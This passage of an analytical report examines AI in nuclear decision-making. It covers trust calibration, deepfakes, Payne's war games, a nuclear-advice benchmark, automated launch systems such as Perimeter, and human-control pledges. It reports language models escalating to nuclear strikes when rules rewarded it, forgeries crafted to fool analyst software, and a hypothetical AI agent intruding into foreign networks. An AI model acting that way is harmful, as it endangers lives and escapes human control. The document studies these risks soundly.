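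The participants were ordinary adults, and misjudging an aircraft on a screen had no consequences for them. Warning officers train for years and know what a mistake could do, so they may well be more careful. But a president and most of the advisers on an emergency call are not AI specialists. Many probably know a little about AI, the level at which Horowitz and Kahn found the most misplaced trust.

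### Overtrust, undertrust and calibration

Horowitz expects trust in military AI to pass through three stages as the technology matures:

| Stage | Trust compared with the real quality of the AI | Effect on nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
| Overtrust | Too high | Officers believe false alarms, and leaders take chances in a crisis because they overrate their AI surveillance |
| Undertrust | Too low | Officers ignore software that could have exposed a false alarm |
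| Calibration | About right | Lowest, because people use the AI where it works and check it where it doesn't |

He considers the first stage the most dangerous. The risk is greatest when enthusiasm leads armed forces to deploy a system with unsolved reliability problems. AI that is obviously poor is safer in this respect because armed forces leave it in the laboratory.

His example of undertrust comes from the American Civil War. Breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature when the war began, but leading Union generals preferred the muzzle-loaders their soldiers knew, which probably hurt their army's performance. The nuclear equivalent would be a government that rejects a good program for filtering out false missile tracks and keeps relying on tired people and old computers.

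Whether distrust is dangerous also depends on what the machine reports. A country with submarines at sea can take the risk of doubting a reported attack, but doubting a report that an alarm is false could start a war. Officers should therefore demand more evidence before believing an alarm than before believing an all-clear. Training that simply tells them to be sceptical of AI would make them doubt both. An enemy might try to trick the software into giving an all-clear during a real attack, but that wouldn't stop the submarines from retaliating.

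Horowitz suggests that a little too much distrust of AI could be a useful hedge in detecting missile attacks. He also describes his model as notional. Some technologies, such as DVD players, were never hyped, and an early accident could push armed forces from overtrusting AI to rejecting it for a long time.

The third stage is the hardest to reach in nuclear matters. Weather forecasters learn how far to trust their models because they find out the next day whether it rained. A warning crew sees few alarms and has never seen an attack, so it gets almost no feedback on its most important judgement, whether an attack is real. Each update may also change how the software behaves, so the trust officers have learned to place in one version may be wrong for the next. Horowitz recommends teaching officers, commanders and policymakers about the limits of the algorithms they use. That should help,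 given what he and Kahn found about knowledge, though a short course might only move people from knowing nothing to knowing a little.

### Fabricated media in a crisis

A hostile government or a private citizen can use AI to fake a recording of a general ordering an attack, a video of a burning city or a satellite picture of missile launchers leaving their garrison. The fake would have to fool professional analysts who have other sources to change an intelligence estimate directly. It could more easily reach leaders through the news or their own phones, or anger the public so much that restraint became politically difficult.

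During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a video seemed to show the Pakistani military's spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Several Indian news outlets reported his words as real. Bellingcat, a group that investigates online footage, found that the video was an altered recording of a press conference from the previous year.

On 15 May, five days after the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that a British newspaper, the *Daily Telegraph*, had hailed Pakistan's air force as king of the skies. The Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* reported that the front page behind this claim was fake. Dar was a senior official and had had days to check it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) notes that American and Pakistani leaders have both reacted to AI-generated images online and spread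 them.

Neither of these fakes concerned nuclear weapons, and there is no public evidence that either changed a military decision. A more alarming falsehood, which didn't need AI, was the rumour that Indian strikes had caused a radiation leak at Kirana Hills, a Pakistani site with a nuclear past. It spread until the International Atomic Energy Agency said that no leak had occurred. AI makes such stories easier to produce and more convincing, but people already believed crude ones.

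A fake is most dangerous when leaders must decide how to respond before anyone can check it. Journalists and analysts can usually expose a forged video within about a day, which is soon enough if a government is considering retaliating next week but could be too late if leaders expect an attack within the hour.

Convincing fakes also make true statements easier to doubt. If Indian officials had already seen several forged videos of Pakistani leaders by 10 May, they might have wondered whether the defence minister's denial of a National Command Authority meeting was real. A secure line between the two militaries helps because a forger can't easily get onto it.

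Forgers can also try to fool software. According to AI Frontiers, recent Chinese war games have explored how each side's AI could distort what the other side's AI perceives. If an analyst's program accepts a forged image and gives it a high confidence score, the image reaches leaders as intelligence that software has already vetted. Automation bias would then make the forgery harder to catch.

### Payne's simulated crises

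Large language models, AI systems that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing, can give a leader a recommendation in plain language, along with reasons for it. To study how these models reason about nuclear war, Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play opposing national leaders. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

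The two imaginary countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had the better nuclear arsenal and the other the larger army. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Neither model was shown the other's choice until both had moved.

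They chose from a ladder of 30 actions, running from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score, but the models saw only descriptions. These are some of the nuclear rungs:

| Score | Action | Does a nuclear weapon hit the enemy? |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | Announce that nuclear use is under consideration | No |
| 450 | Strike a military target with a tactical nuclear weapon | Yes |
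| 725 | Make several tactical strikes and threaten strategic ones | Yes |
| 850 | Threaten major cities and demand surrender | No |
| 950 | Prepare a strategic strike and give a last warning | No |
| 1000 | Attack the capital and population centres | Yes |

Payne also built accidents into the simulation. Whenever a model chose an action at 125 or above, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the simulation would replace it with one that was one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. If the chance were 10 per cent per action, 15 such actions would give about a 79 per cent chance of at least one accident. At least one occurred in 86 per cent of the games.

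None of the models ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when they were losing. The most accommodating action they chose was to return their forces to the starting line, which made up about 7 per cent of their choices. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated on the next turn only a quarter of the time.

### What "95 per cent" counts

Press accounts of the study disagree about what its most quoted number measures. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to threats, but the same page quotes Payne saying that 95 per cent of games "saw tactical nuclear use". AI Frontiers says the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95 per cent of the time.

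The paper reports that both sides made at least a nuclear threat in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). In the same number of games, at least one side reached a score of 450 or more, which Payne labels tactical use. Both figures are shares of games and do not mean that the models chose nuclear weapons on 95 per cent of their turns.

The second figure may overstate use, because the range above 450 includes the threats at 850 and 950. A model that jumped straight to threatening cities would count as having used tactical weapons even if it fired none. Payne mentions three cases in which a state made such a threat before anyone had fired a nuclear weapon. If those were three different games and nobody fired later in any of them, the true figure would be 17 of 21, or 81 per cent. That is still very high compared with real nuclear-armed states, none of which has used a nuclear weapon since 1945.

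Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game in which both sides feared a first strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose lower levels of escalation, 725 and 950, and the accident rule raised both to 1000. In the 725 case, GPT-5.2 had described its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". Claude never went beyond threatening cities.

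### The effect of deadlines

GPT-5.2 changed most between the nine games without a deadline and the twelve with one. Its score reached 450 or more in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It never beat another model without a deadline, but won three-quarters of its games with one. Its median peak score rose from 175 to 900. In one game against itself without a deadline, neither side went past the mildest nuclear threat in 40 turns.

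Payne suggests that training models to prefer harmless answers gives them a high threshold for escalation, but that they can still cross it under enough pressure. An official who tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises might therefore conclude that it was a cautious adviser, and then consult it when an ultimatum was about to expire.

But a deadline in the simulation differs from one in a real crisis. When time ran out, the game ended and the side with more territory won, so a nuclear strike on the last turn couldn't bring retaliation. GPT-5.2 took this into account in a race for mineral deposits. It wrote that "there is no future turn to recover" before using a tactical nuclear weapon, and it won. A real leader who fires a nuclear weapon an hour before an ultimatum expires could still face retaliation afterwards.

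The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories from those without. In one, losing meant the destruction of the regime, and in another, the winner took everything. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's. The models weren't short of time to think either, so the results are weak evidence of how haste affects people.

### Games that reward escalation

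The most serious objection to the study is that its rules favoured escalation. Whichever side chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities counted for much less until someone had used a nuclear weapon, so a small nuclear strike made later threats more valuable. A model that made a concession would normally have lost territory.

The rules also left out most of what makes mutual deterrence work. The game counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose strategic nuclear war on the same turn, so a side that attacked alone could win. In the first-strike scenario, the models were told that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate", which is the opposite of assured retaliation. A model that launched a nuclear attack under such instructions may only have been following them.

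Even then, not all the models obeyed. In the same scenario, Claude reasoned that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate and that acting on it could start the war it was trying to prevent. Its first move was to return its forces to their starting positions. This is close to what one would want from a human adviser given an uncertain warning.

Another objection is that the games were unrealistic. The prompts mentioned allies, public opinion and coups, but the games had no cabinet that could refuse an order, no general who could resign and no one with family in a target city. The models were also nearly outdated, and their developers have since released newer ones. Payne himself warns that 21 games are too few for confidence in every finding.

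The study is therefore good evidence that a language model can reason fluently toward nuclear use when a game rewards it, and that different models behave very differently under the same rules. It can't show how likely a real crisis is to turn nuclear, even one in which leaders took a model's advice. The rules also strongly affect the outcome, and under different rules the models in League and Dawson's game avoided war.

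### Advice without a game to win

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) removes the scoring. It gave eight models 151 short scenarios written by experts in international relations. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state in a crisis had to decide how far to escalate. The model had to recommend one of five courses: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 questions by changing the country and adding or removing sentences, and put each question to every model five times.

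In these crises, each model recommended using a nuclear weapon in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues worry that advisory tools that suggest nuclear threats this readily could help make them seem normal.

Payne's results differ from the benchmark's partly because his figure covers whole games, while the benchmark's covers single answers. An average game lasted about 16 turns, or 32 decisions across both sides. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 48 per cent of games would include it. Even a model that rarely recommends a nuclear strike could therefore do so at some point in a long war. The rest of the gap probably comes from the scoring and the more extreme stories in Payne's games.

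The benchmark also shows how unstable the advice can be. The models often gave different answers when the researchers asked exactly the same question again, with only the order of the options changed:

| Model | Crisis questions with the same answer all five times | Crisis questions with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
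| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| Average of all eight models | 43% | 24% |

If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, a staff officer who asks it five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once. A hawkish official could then pass on that answer and omit the others. An honest official could instead treat the varying answers as a sign that the model's advice on that question deserves little weight. Consistent advice isn't necessarily safe either, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

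On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this a bias because countries have different nuclear doctrines, and Pakistan's threatens early use.

These differences would matter if American analysts used a model to forecast North Korea's actions. A model that predicts nuclear threats from Pyongyang might be right, or might be repeating North Korea's reputation from the training data. Either way, the prediction would raise the analysts' estimate of how likely an enemy attack is, which is one of the two numbers that the pressure to strike first depends on.

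Three of the eight models became significantly more likely to threaten or use nuclear weapons when told that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was an option. The largest increase was 8 percentage points, for DeepSeek. GPT-5.2 changed much more when Payne set a deadline, but the two tests differ too much to compare directly.

Multiple-choice questions leave out much of what a real adviser does. The models couldn't ask for more information, propose a private message to the other side or suggest a conditional offer. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19 per cent of their answers about crises. Reviewers could match most of the models' alternatives to an existing option, and only one of the 40 alternatives across all subjects included anything nuclear.

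### Comparisons with human experts

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave their scenarios to people, so their results can't show whether the models are more aggressive than human advisers. Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They had 214 national security experts play a war game about a fictional US-China crisis, then had language models simulate the same teams.

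The models' choices were similar overall to the experts', but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected them strongly. They were also poor at imitating individual people. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its choices. The game had no nuclear options, as Jensen and colleagues point out, so it doesn't show how either group would have treated nuclear weapons.

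The models in that study are now outdated, as are those in another 2024 study, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, in which most models escalated and a few games ended in nuclear use. We can learn little about current models from those results, though the method has held up better. Without human answers to the same questions, we can't tell whether a model that makes a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of its answers is reckless or is recommending about what a room of experts would. Jensen and colleagues decided against collecting such answers because experts disagree so much that the study would have needed a very wide range of experts, but they list it as future work.

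### Influence without launch authority

A common reply to these studies is that nobody intends to let a language model launch a nuclear weapon. AI Frontiers argues that leaders wouldn't hand over the most important decision of their lives, or follow a machine's advice against their own judgement, because politicians are usually confident in themselves. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions. Armed forces don't always publish their most secret projects, but the point about leaders is persuasive.

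Payne agrees that no one proposes to give models this authority, but replies that AI already supports intelligence analysis, logistics and military decisions, and that its role in judging escalation and communicating in a crisis is likely to grow. In conventional war, for example, the United States used Claude to list and rank targets in Iran. A leader who would never ask a chatbot whether to launch may still read a briefing that a model has summarised, or choose from options that a model helped to draft.

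A model can influence a decision this way even if no one defers to it. If it leaves out a doubt about the intelligence, the leader never has a chance to weigh that doubt. The first ideas in a crisis also tend to keep their influence. AI Frontiers notes that officials proposed many of the most dangerous options of the Cuban Missile Crisis in its first days and rejected them after longer discussion. A model can produce a list of options within minutes, before anyone has had time to object to them.

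The same speed could widen the discussion. A tired staff that has thought of two options can ask a model for ten more, or for the best argument against the plan everyone prefers. Whether this helps depends on who is using the model and why, because an adviser who looks for reasons to wait or to strike will find them.

None of these experiments gave a model's advice to a human leader who could reject it. Jensen and colleagues call for research on how people and models decide together, which is the situation governments are creating. Until someone does that research, the effect of such advice on nuclear decisions must largely be inferred from separate evidence on how much people trust machines and on what machines recommend.

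### Using models to explore escalation

Language models may be more useful before a crisis than during one. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, the researcher Leo Keay argues that simulation can help people see how a war might escalate. Nuclear strategists have few real crises to study, and war games with human players take so much effort that they can run only a handful. A model can play through a scenario hundreds of times while a researcher changes one condition after another.

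Keay gives his model nuclear doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, and makes it weigh escalation against restraint. His scenarios include a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war between the United States, China and Russia in 2035. In his games, a side tended to turn to nuclear weapons when it was about to lose the regional war, well before its survival was in danger. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and most games ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining.

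If that pattern is right, the danger comes when a campaign collapses rather than when a state does, which matters for the argument about fast conventional war. Keay reports that exercises with human players suggested the same pattern. But his model's instructions included lessons from such exercises, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. His results also differ sharply from Payne's, which again suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the design.

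Running the model more often doesn't solve this problem, because every game reflects the same training data and instructions. A thousand games can give a precise estimate of what that model does, but they leave the real probability of nuclear use as uncertain as before. A planner who read "nuclear use in 12 per cent of simulations" as a forecast would be making the mistake that Horowitz associates with overtrust.

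Keay says he aims to explore possibilities, not predict outcomes, and the percentages matter less for that purpose. If one game in a thousand shows that a particular radar strike could look like the start of a nuclear attack, planners can ask people who know the enemy's command system whether this is plausible. If it is, they can change the plan in peacetime, when they have months to do it. This helps only if planners check the individual steps, and the benefit would disappear if they used the simulation to convince themselves that a limited nuclear war would stay limited.

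## Automated launch, human control and agreements between rivals

A language model that advises a leader can't launch anything. But a government could build a machine that fires nuclear weapons itself, or one that, without a leader's order, gives someone else the power to fire them.

### Why automate retaliation?

An enemy that can't destroy all of a country's missiles may still hope to kill the few people who can order a launch. An automatic launch system takes away that hope, because retaliation no longer depends on anyone surviving to order it. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who have called for the United States to build such a system because, they argue, hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones leave leaders too little time to respond.

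Such a system could also make leaders more patient. Under the earlier rule for launch on warning, the less a country would lose by waiting, the more certain its leaders need to be before launching. Suppose the harm from starting a nuclear war over a false alarm is 100 points, and leaders who fear decapitation put the harm from waiting at 50. They should launch once they are 67 per cent sure the attack is real. If automatic retaliation cut the harm from waiting to 10, they should hold back until they are 91 per cent sure.

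But the system might also launch by mistake. Suppose it would prevent one nuclear attack every 2,000 years on average. It makes the country safer only if it launches by mistake less often than that. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 6,000 years of operation without a mistaken launch, and simulations could replace only some of those years.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, Perimeter did nothing until someone activated it. It then monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it checked whether its communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link had failed, the system treated the leaders as dead and gave launch authority to a lower-ranking official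 in a protected bunker.

Horowitz writes that experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. In most accounts, the system would notify the Soviet General Staff and wait for a response, then transfer authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order. His sources include interviews from the early 1990s with former Soviet officials. Russia may still operate some version of Perimeter.

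According to most accounts, Perimeter left the last step to a person, so it could not start a nuclear war alone. It also used fixed rules, not AI.

Requiring several conditions at once makes a peacetime accident very unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sensors have a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly detecting a nuclear explosion in a given year, the link has a 1 in 100 chance of being down at that moment, and the official has a 1 in 10 chance of launching by mistake. The chance of an accidental launch that year is then 1 in a million.

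In a conventional war, one event could meet several conditions. A heavy strike on a command bunker might trigger the seismic sensors, cut the link and convince the official that the country was under nuclear attack. If the three chances rose to 1 in 20, 1 in 2 and 1 in 2, the combined chance would be 1 in 80. The radiation readings should reveal the mistake, unless the strike also hit a nuclear site.

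### Giving up control to make a threat believable

Automation can also help a state win a confrontation. Schelling compared nuclear crises to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car has an advantage, because the other driver knows they will crash unless he swerves.

A nuclear threat against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe. Putting soldiers in charge of the launch makes it only slightly more believable, since they don't want to die any more than their leader does. A computer will carry out the threat regardless of the consequences, unless its programmers design it to take them into account.

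Automated launch can strengthen both deterrence and blackmail. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) classifies Dead Hand as fundamentally defensive because its purpose was to guarantee retaliation for a nuclear first strike. But a state could invade a neighbour and set a similar system to fire if anyone came to the neighbour's aid. The two systems could use much the same hardware and differ only in what triggers them.

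For a blackmailer, a more believable threat is also a more dangerous one. Suppose it gains 100 points if its opponent backs down, gains nothing if the opponent fights and no nuclear weapon goes off, and loses 2,000 points in a nuclear war. If *p* is the chance that a nuclear war follows when the opponent defies the threat, making the threat is worthwhile only if the chance of defiance is below

100 / (100 + 2,000 × *p*)

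A leader who keeps control might have only a 5 per cent chance of carrying out the threat, so making it is worth the risk as long as the chance of defiance is below 50 per cent. If a machine has a 90 per cent chance of carrying it out, the chance of defiance must be below about 5 per cent. The blackmailer must also consider the risk that the machine fires even if nobody defies the threat.

He could try to avoid this by announcing an automatic system while secretly keeping the power to stop it. But a rival can't see what is in a computer the way it can see a steering wheel fly out of a car. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state could make its claim more believable with a demonstration, a public announcement or private messages. They argue that even a doubtful claim adds some pressure, because the target can't be sure it is false.

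### The Estonia experiment

Schwartz and Horowitz tested how British adults and members of Parliament (MPs) respond to automation. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain or elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

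In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch. In the other, an AI system launches automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect NATO launching a missile or deploying strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order.

| Sample | Effect of automation on the perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Effect on support for attacking anyway | Effect on the perceived chance of an accidental launch |
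|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (about 39% in both versions) | 9 points lower | No significant difference |

The first version of the text included a sentence stressing that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped it from the two later studies because it might have exaggerated the effect.

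Their theory is that automation makes a threat more believable, which makes people back down. Only the first study clearly found both effects. In the second, people found the automated threat more believable but weren't significantly more willing to back down, while the MPs were more willing to back down but didn't find the threat any more believable.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, because nobody can bargain with it. The MPs may also have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to give voters for backing down. The result could also be due to chance. If automation had no effect on MPs, a result this strong would still appear on at least one of three independent measures about 6 per cent of the time.

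Even if the effect is real, it might not be large enough to help a blackmailer. In the first study, between 42 and 47 per cent of respondents still supported crossing Putin's line, depending on the version. Public support isn't the same as the chance that a government would fight, but it is far above the 5 per cent limit in the earlier calculation.

The intelligence confirmation probably made the automated threat more effective than it would be in a real crisis. If people had thought there was only a 1 in 3 chance the system existed, and the effect shrank in proportion, the 12-point increase would have been about 4 points. But a real leader might be more frightened than someone answering a survey.

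### Which states are likely to automate

Horowitz proposes that the more confident a state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI in its nuclear forces in dangerous ways. Automation adds speed and endurance but reduces reliability, and a state that is already sure it can retaliate has little reason to give up reliability for them.

The proposition fits the United States, whose senior officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks. In 2016, while the Air Force was developing its B-21 bomber, the general in charge of its nuclear bombers and missiles said he planned to keep a crew aboard: "I like the man in the loop." The proposition also fits the idea that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted to automate.

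Russia fits the proposition less easily. It has one of the two largest arsenals and submarines at sea, yet it inherited Perimeter and is interested in uncrewed nuclear weapons. One explanation is its weakness in conventional forces. Another is that a state can be confident in its weapons but not in its command system. A leader with a thousand hidden warheads could still fear that one missile would kill everyone able to order their use. The proposition is more convincing if confidence in the second strike includes confidence that someone will survive to order it.

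The type of government may also matter. An autocrat may worry that soldiers would refuse an order to launch, and software lets him rely on fewer people to carry it out. Autocrats also dislike giving up power, but a system that acts only after the leader's death takes no power from him while he is alive. It could still endanger him, since plotters who cut his communications might cause the system to register him as dead.

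The proposition covers states that automate because they are afraid. A state with a very secure second strike could still automate to win a crisis, as in the Estonia scenario. Schwartz and Horowitz think this incentive is somewhat limited, because the MPs' belief in the threat did not change.

Horowitz presents the link between confidence and automation as an empirical question that the coming years will help to answer. If the link holds, a country that uses AI to track its rival's missiles gives that rival a reason to automate its launch system. The first country would then have better targeting but would face a less reliable launch system.

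### Promises to keep humans in control

In July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a joint paper on responsible nuclear practices to the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference. Horowitz cites it as a statement that the three countries won't integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. In its nuclear policy review that year, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by ..." to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

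Perry World House, which Horowitz directs, nevertheless writes that governments have made no formal commitments to renounce AI launch. These positions are compatible because a statement isn't a treaty. It includes no inspections, and a later leader can abandon it without breaking any law. Negotiators at the 2026 review conference couldn't even keep wording on human control in the draft.

Russia has made no such pledge, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an American arms-control official, called on Russia and China to match the American pledge. In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) finds that despite the lack of a Russian pledge, there is an apparent consensus in Moscow that humans should stay in control, alongside a debate about automating parts of early warning and nuclear command. She quotes Russian defence ministry experts who wrote in 2021 that AI should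 analyse the situation while officials keep the final decision.

Governments also haven't agreed what human control means. A SIPRI report, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), finds broad support for the principle but no clear list of the actions that must remain under human oversight. Some people mean a human "in the loop", who must approve an action before it happens, while others mean a human "on the loop", who supervises the machine and can stop it.

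A promise that a human will always make the final decision would not rule out Perimeter, because an official in a bunker still makes it. It would also let a government use software to decide whether an attack is under way, as long as a person then ordered the launch. To rule out either arrangement, states would have to specify which human decides and what that person must be able to check.

The existing promises of human control are easy to make because most leaders want to keep control anyway. Horowitz expects states that are less sure they could retaliate after a nuclear attack to be less willing to sign an agreement on human control. Those states are also the most tempted by automation. Promises from other states could still help, because a government that had publicly rejected automatic launch would find it harder to threaten it, and its rivals would have less reason to build automated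 systems of their own.

### How much a human in the loop helps

A person can prevent a launch over a false alarm only by noticing the mistake in time and refusing to act on it. Suppose software recommends a launch in response to 100 false alarms, and the officer has no time to judge 25 of them. Suppose also that a careful officer would reject 60 of the other 75 recommendations, while one affected by automation bias would reject only 15.

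| Arrangement | False launches with a careful officer | False launches with a trusting officer |
|---|---|---|
| The officer must approve the launch | 15 | 60 |
| The launch goes ahead unless the officer stops it | 40 | 85 |
| No officer | 100 | 100 |

A human lowers the risk in every case, but an officer who trusts the machine and can only stop it prevents just 15 of the 100 false launches. If the machine needs approval, it won't launch when nobody answers, but an enemy can then prevent retaliation by killing the officer. Perimeter avoided that problem by treating the leaders' silence as a sign that they were dead, so a broken communications link would move the system closer to launching.

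The officer also needs independent evidence to check the machine against. Petrov could reject the 1983 alarm because he knew facts that the satellites didn't supply. An officer who sees only a summary written by the same software that raised the alarm has no such evidence, however much time is left. Officers also need to know that they can say no without being punished, but Petrov's superiors reprimanded him.

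Having a human in the loop can increase the risk if it leads a government to accept less reliable software. Suppose that, because an officer will review every alarm, the government accepts a program that raises ten times as many false ones. Even the careful officer in the table would then approve 150 false launches for every 100 that the better program would have caused with no officer.

Pledges about launch decisions also don't cover much of what AI does before a launch. Zatsepina cites a warning by the writer Ross Andersen that an AI with no authority over nuclear weapons could escalate a conflict so quickly that panicked leaders launch them. Humans would still have made the decision, as the pledges require, but AI would have helped create the situation they were responding to.

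### Different ideas of deterrence

A machine that works as intended could still produce a wrong assessment of an opponent if its designers misunderstand how that opponent behaves. Zatsepina argues that this is a serious danger between Russia and the West because they understand deterrence differently.

In Western usage, deterrence mainly means threatening a response so that the other side doesn't act. The Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". It can include acting first, in peace as well as in war, and it combines nuclear weapons with conventional strikes, diplomacy and information operations. Zatsepina concludes that AI systems built on one idea of deterrence may misinterpret signals from a state that follows another.

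Suppose Russia disperses its nuclear missiles early in a crisis to make NATO hold back, and a Western program has to estimate whether this is a warning or the start of an attack. Say the chance of an attack was 2 per cent beforehand, and Russia would disperse its missiles 90 per cent of the time if it were planning one. If the program is set to assume that Russia would disperse them only 10 per cent of the time when it is not planning an attack, its estimate rises to 16 per cent. If Russia would actually do so 60 per cent of the time in that case, as a warning, the estimate should be 3 per cent.

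Human analysts can make the same mistake. Zatsepina cites research showing that Western analysts tend to assume Russian strategists think as they do. AI might learn that assumption from its training data and use it to produce estimates that look precise. But a government could give the software Russian doctrine and ask how Moscow would interpret each action, which might correct the analysts' error. Zatsepina mentions the view that AI could help leaders understand their adversaries' motives and red lines, but thinks this would require more trust and openness than now exists.

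Better software also can't remove uncertainty that Russia creates on purpose. Its 2024 nuclear doctrine calls for keeping an adversary unsure of the "scale, time and place" of retaliation. Russian military thinkers have a concept called reflexive control, which means shaping what an opponent sees so that it freely chooses what Russia wants. If an opponent relies on AI to sort information, Russia can try to deceive the AI as well as the people using it.

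Zatsepina's argument is conceptual, and she makes no claim about how far Russia has put AI into its nuclear decisions. The contrast she draws can also be overstated, because the United States deliberately leaves open when it would launch its missiles, and its officials talk about limited nuclear options too. Different ideas of deterrence could plausibly cause errors, but no one has measured how much AI would add to them.

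### The US–China incident channel

After a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced on 25 September 2026 that they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to statements from both governments quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also said they would hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. The White House called these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

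InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and didn't say which incidents would justify a message or what information each side would share.

On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command" of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later there was no public information on who would staff the channel or what procedure would follow an alert.

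The planned US-China AI incident channel seems to be mainly for accidents with civilian AI, not military crises. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious one must be before they notify each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, adds that word of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

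If an American company's AI agent accidentally entered a Chinese network that also carried nuclear warning data, and the two governments had no channel for discussing it, Beijing might assume that Washington was preparing an attack. A message explaining that it was an accident could help, but a government that really was attacking might say the same.

Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the intrusion is a deliberate attack. Suppose also that the United States would apologise 90 per cent of the time after an accident, and 50 per cent of the time after an attack, falsely claiming it was an accident. The apology would lower Beijing's estimate of the chance that the intrusion was an attack only to 36 per cent. If the message included details that an attacker would reveal only 10 per cent of the time, such as the agent's code and a way to shut it down, the estimate would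 fall to 10 per cent. The channel's value therefore depends heavily on what each side is willing to reveal.

A hotline also depends on someone answering. India and Pakistan had a military hotline in May 2025, but Pakistan had to wait hours on 10 May for the call that led to the ceasefire.

### Rules for incidents between autonomous forces

Agreements about AI outside nuclear systems could prevent some clashes that might lead to nuclear use. Horowitz proposes an autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. The 1972 agreement used notifications and shared information to reduce misunderstandings between the two navies, and he thinks it slightly lowered the risk of accidental conflict.

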